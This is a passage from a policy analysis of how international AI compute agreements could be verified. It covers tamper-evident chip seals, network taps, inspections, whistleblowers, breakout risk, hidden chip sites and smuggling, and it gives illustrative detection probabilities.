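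Ansari argues that the right standard is tamper-evident assurance like the IAEA's. For companies and criminal groups, he says, bypassing the hardware has to cost more than complying. For states, it is enough if an attack leaves signs that others can find through inspections, laboratory cross-sections of chips or inconsistencies in a register. He bases this on his view that physical attacks on individual chips don't scale. The standard also suits inspection by sampling, which is best at finding widespread tampering.

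The comparison with the IAEA is weaker support. Ansari notes that border detectors can pick up nuclear material but not AI chips, that a stolen model can be copied while uranium can't, and that the nuclear system took decades to build. Seals also can't reveal the manufacturing back doors that he considers the greater threat from states. He doesn't say how likely detection has to be, and on the figures in the table above, the standard is adequate if inspections catch 50% of tampered chips but not if they catch 0.1%.

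Aarne and Petrie want hardware that can resist tampering by states. A flexHEG device set to enforce rules would block forbidden work even after its owner stopped cooperating. But they concede that the enclosure could not at first be considered perfectly tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access, so they would keep a register of chips and inspect a random sample for signs of tampering. Governments could do without the register only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof, could always block forbidden work, and did not have to compete with unprotected chips. Aarne and Petrie think these conditions are very unlikely to hold when governments first rely on flexHEG. Their system would therefore need much the same inspectors as Ansari's for its first years.

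To build trust in the enclosure, they suggest that two rival blocs each design one and put one inside the other, so that each side only has to trust its own. The added cost could be modest in theory, but each extra wall would make it harder to cool the chips.

Cankaya expects less of the hardware than either. He thinks full assurance against tampering by a highly capable adversary is unlikely soon, if ever, and that seals and manufacturing fingerprints are only a helpful extra. His design therefore treats the AI chips as untrusted. Small devices tap the network cables and record cryptographic fingerprints of the traffic. Inspectors can later demand the original data behind a random sample of the fingerprints, and trusted computers inside the building rerun the work to check it against that data. To cheat, the owner would have to make the taps produce plausible false records, because missing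 records would expose the cheating.

This moves the problem of tampering from the chips to the taps and cables, which are simpler and easier to examine. This approach works only while nobody can connect the chips to a network that bypasses the taps. Cankaya would therefore have inspectors continuously monitor the cabling, the perimeter, everyone who enters, and the equipment they touch. Cameras and sensors could do some of this monitoring, and guards from varied backgrounds could do the rest.

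Continuous monitoring by people is expensive because keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time employees. A site with six posts would need about thirty, the size of the American team that lived at Votkinsk. Checking 299 seals a month at five minutes each takes about 300 hours a year. Guards are better value where the seals are unproven or the forbidden work could be done quickly, but they would be wasteful at a small site whose chips could not do much harm. Cankaya presents his design as a working draft and asks experts to find its faults, so nobody yet knows how hard it would be to bypass the taps in a real data centre.

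Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification, each meant to verify compliance on its own. The layers are security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The chips' security features must be at least tamper-evident, and they must be randomly inspected unless they are also tamper-proof.

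If each of six layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, a cheating state would escape detection only 1.6% of the time. But a state that used a small, loyal and closely watched team could weaken whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence all at once. If all three failed, it would escape 12.5% of the time. Baker and colleagues also say that the chip-based layer and the two that use external devices can probably be bypassed until researchers make substantial progress, which leaves detection at first mostly to the layers that depend on people.

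Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it and those people are less loyal. If 50 people know and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 64% chance that someone will. The chance falls to 18% if only ten people know, and to about 10% if 50 know but each has only a 0.2% chance of reporting it. Baker and colleagues propose financial rewards, anonymous reporting and regular meetings between employees and inspectors to make reports more likely. They count 85 core contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 712 to Google's Gemini, so a secret project to train a leading model might involve hundreds of people. They expect that number to fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

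Whistleblowers also strengthen technical defences, because a state that wants to cheat needs people to find flaws in seals, open enclosures and alter chip designs, and any of them could report it. A whistleblower programme is therefore worth running even where the seals seem sound. The inspected state also has to trust the inspection devices, since a camera, tap or seal reader made by a rival could be used for spying or sabotage.

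### Breakout

Tamper evidence doesn't stop a state that has decided to leave the agreement, because the chips keep working after the seals are broken. The 60-day run on 10,000 chips described above takes 600,000 chip-days. If the state broke all its seals and used all 100,000 chips, it could finish in six days, or somewhat longer because large training runs don't divide perfectly. Inspectors would know on the first day, but other governments would have about a week to respond, compared with the months they had after North Korea cut its seals.

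Aarne and Petrie call this store of unrestricted computing power a "compute overhang". Everyone has one in an agreement that only verifies compliance, so a sudden and dangerous race could start if the agreement collapsed. They add that this danger might discourage cheating. In their example, raising the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 33% means a state should comply unless it is almost certain to win.

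Locks in the chips could slow a breakout. If the locks use licences that allow a certain amount of work, the delay depends on the size of the allowance. If each chip had enough left for three days' work, the 100,000 chips could do 300,000 chip-days, half of the forbidden run, before they stopped. An allowance for a week would be enough to finish it. Once the allowance ran out, the state would have to break the locks to continue, and it would no longer care about leaving marks. With the invented figures used earlier for Petrie's security blocks, a hundred machines would need almost a year to unlock 10,000 chips. So even a treaty depends on hardware that resists tampering unaided to guard against breakout.

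If one side secretly finds a way around locks, it gains a bigger lead than it would by breaking seals, because its rivals are still bound. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state with the right to approve updates could disable its rivals' chips by refusing to sign their updates, while its own chips kept running. They suggest letting other approvers extend the existing software's life, but a state could then secretly extend old software for its own use. According to Ansari, states that import chips will also resist giving anyone the power to switch the chips off, a power that the IAEA doesn't have over nuclear plants.

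Governments may not be able to tell when a breakout has begun. Iran withdrew access in stages, and a state with AI chips might start by refusing one visit on safety grounds. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could presume that a refusal to cooperate hides a violation, or that the agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. Because governments would have only days to respond, the agreement would also need to say how many hours of missed access count as a refusal.

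### Undeclared and home-made chips

Seals provide no evidence about chips that inspectors don't know exist. A hidden site with 5,000 undeclared chips could do the same 600,000 chip-days of work in 120 days. Those chips would be about 0.1% of the roughly 4.5 million that Epoch AI could not trace to a company.

According to Baker and colleagues, a verification scheme is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational state will cheat in the way inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors have an 86% chance of detecting tampering but a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, the state will build the hidden site. Better seals would then achieve almost nothing. Baker and colleagues add that a state could combine small violations of several kinds, which this rule ignores.

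Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' records. They expect it to cover most chips fairly easily, since a few companies hold them in large data centres. But they admit that nobody could conclusively prove that a government had no secret data centre, partly because governments can make companies falsify records. Inspectors would have to look for secret sites using satellite images, suppliers' records and informants. Baker and colleagues warn that a well-hidden site would be hard to find with satellite images and inspections, and that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites. They note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

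A state that makes its own chips is harder still to inspect. Aarne and Petrie note that it could produce chips without the agreed protections. They propose putting representatives of each bloc in the factories and sending one finished device in a thousand for detailed testing. If the state slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, testing that sample would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, assuming the test always recognised the alteration. But the test could miss some alterations. Cankaya cites researchers who built a back door by changing only the trace chemicals that control how the silicon conducts. This left the circuit's layout unchanged, and even an electron microscope would have great difficulty detecting it.

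A state that makes enough of its own chips also has less to lose if it is caught, because it has little reason to fear an export ban. Analysts disagree about how close China is to this point. Ansari cites one assessment that its chipmaking is generations behind in important areas, and another that its domestic chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. In his pessimistic scenario, progress in China and in distributed training would weaken the leverage of today's few manufacturers by about 2032, and in his optimistic one by about 2036. These dates are rough, but they leave about as much time as chipmakers would need to develop and spread new protections.

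### When the trade holds

Inspectors can accept tamper evidence instead of tamper resistance under the conditions in the middle columns of this table, with less confidence in the columns further to the right.

| Condition | The trade holds | The trade weakens | The trade fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Inspectors can reach any declared chip at a few hours' notice | The state can delay visits, or the year's quota can run out | The state has shut inspectors out |
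| Indicator | The best attack that testers can find leaves signs that inspectors often notice | Nobody has tested the indicator against a team with a state's resources | The state has an attack that leaves no sign inspectors can find |
| First check | Inspectors examined the chips before the owner was alone with them | Inspectors examined a sample of chips already in use | The chips had a back door from the start |
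| Speed | The forbidden work takes longer than the gap between visits | The state can use a partly trained model | The work takes hours or days |
| Cost of discovery | Governments have agreed in advance on a penalty that outweighs the gain | Governments would have to negotiate a penalty afterwards | The state values the gain more than any likely penalty |
| Other chips | The state's undeclared chips are too few to matter | Nobody knows how many undeclared chips it has | A hidden site can do the forbidden work |
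| Breakout | Other governments can respond before the state finishes the work | They can respond only partly in time | The state can finish before anyone responds |

A single failure is enough to let a state cheat, since the state can choose which weakness to exploit. Some failures can be fixed without better seals. Governments can agree on penalties before a violation, and continuous monitoring can replace visits where forbidden work could be finished between them. If the problem is breakout, where a state breaks the agreement and gets what it wants before others can stop it, only locks in the chips or a faster response by other governments would help.

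### A treaty state and a smuggling network

The state with 100,000 declared chips imports them all, and inspectors record each one at the factory. Inspectors then visit at random about once a month, on two hours' notice. If the state has rehearsed an attack that seal checks detect only 1% of the time, inspectors have a 40% chance of catching the 60-day run. Sending 30 randomly chosen chips to a laboratory after each visit raises that to about 85%, if the laboratory recognises 90% of tampered chips whatever the method. Spreading the work over 1,000 chips for 600 days wouldn't help the state, because inspectors would make about twenty visits in that time and have a 99% chance of catching it.

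Against secret tampering, this treaty can use tamper-evident hardware instead of waiting for chips that resist a state unaided. The suppliers should agree beforehand to stop deliveries after a confirmed violation, which would be a heavy penalty for a state that depends on imports. Once the chance of detecting tampering reaches about 85%, extra inspectors would probably do more good looking for hidden sites than examining more seals. The parties would still have to choose between accepting about six days' warning of a breakout and giving someone the power to withhold licences. If the state later began to make its own chips, the parties would need to reconsider the whole arrangement.

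A smuggling network might buy 2,000 of the same chips through shell companies and sell them to a buyer in a forbidden country. No inspector will visit that buyer, so p is zero and p × C is zero however severe the penalty. Only the cost of defeating the hardware deters the buyer. At the attack costs assumed earlier, unlocking 2,000 chips would cost 11,000 dollars per chip, more than a third of the chip's price. If a laboratory had already developed the attack for 100,000 chips and sold it as a service at cost, the price would be about 1,200 dollars per chip.

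The exporter should therefore spend its money on a separate key for each chip, expiring licences and protection that takes a long time to defeat, with location checks to show which chips have gone missing. Seals might reveal that a distributor had opened servers before an official visited its warehouse, but checking serial numbers would be a cheaper way to find missing chips.
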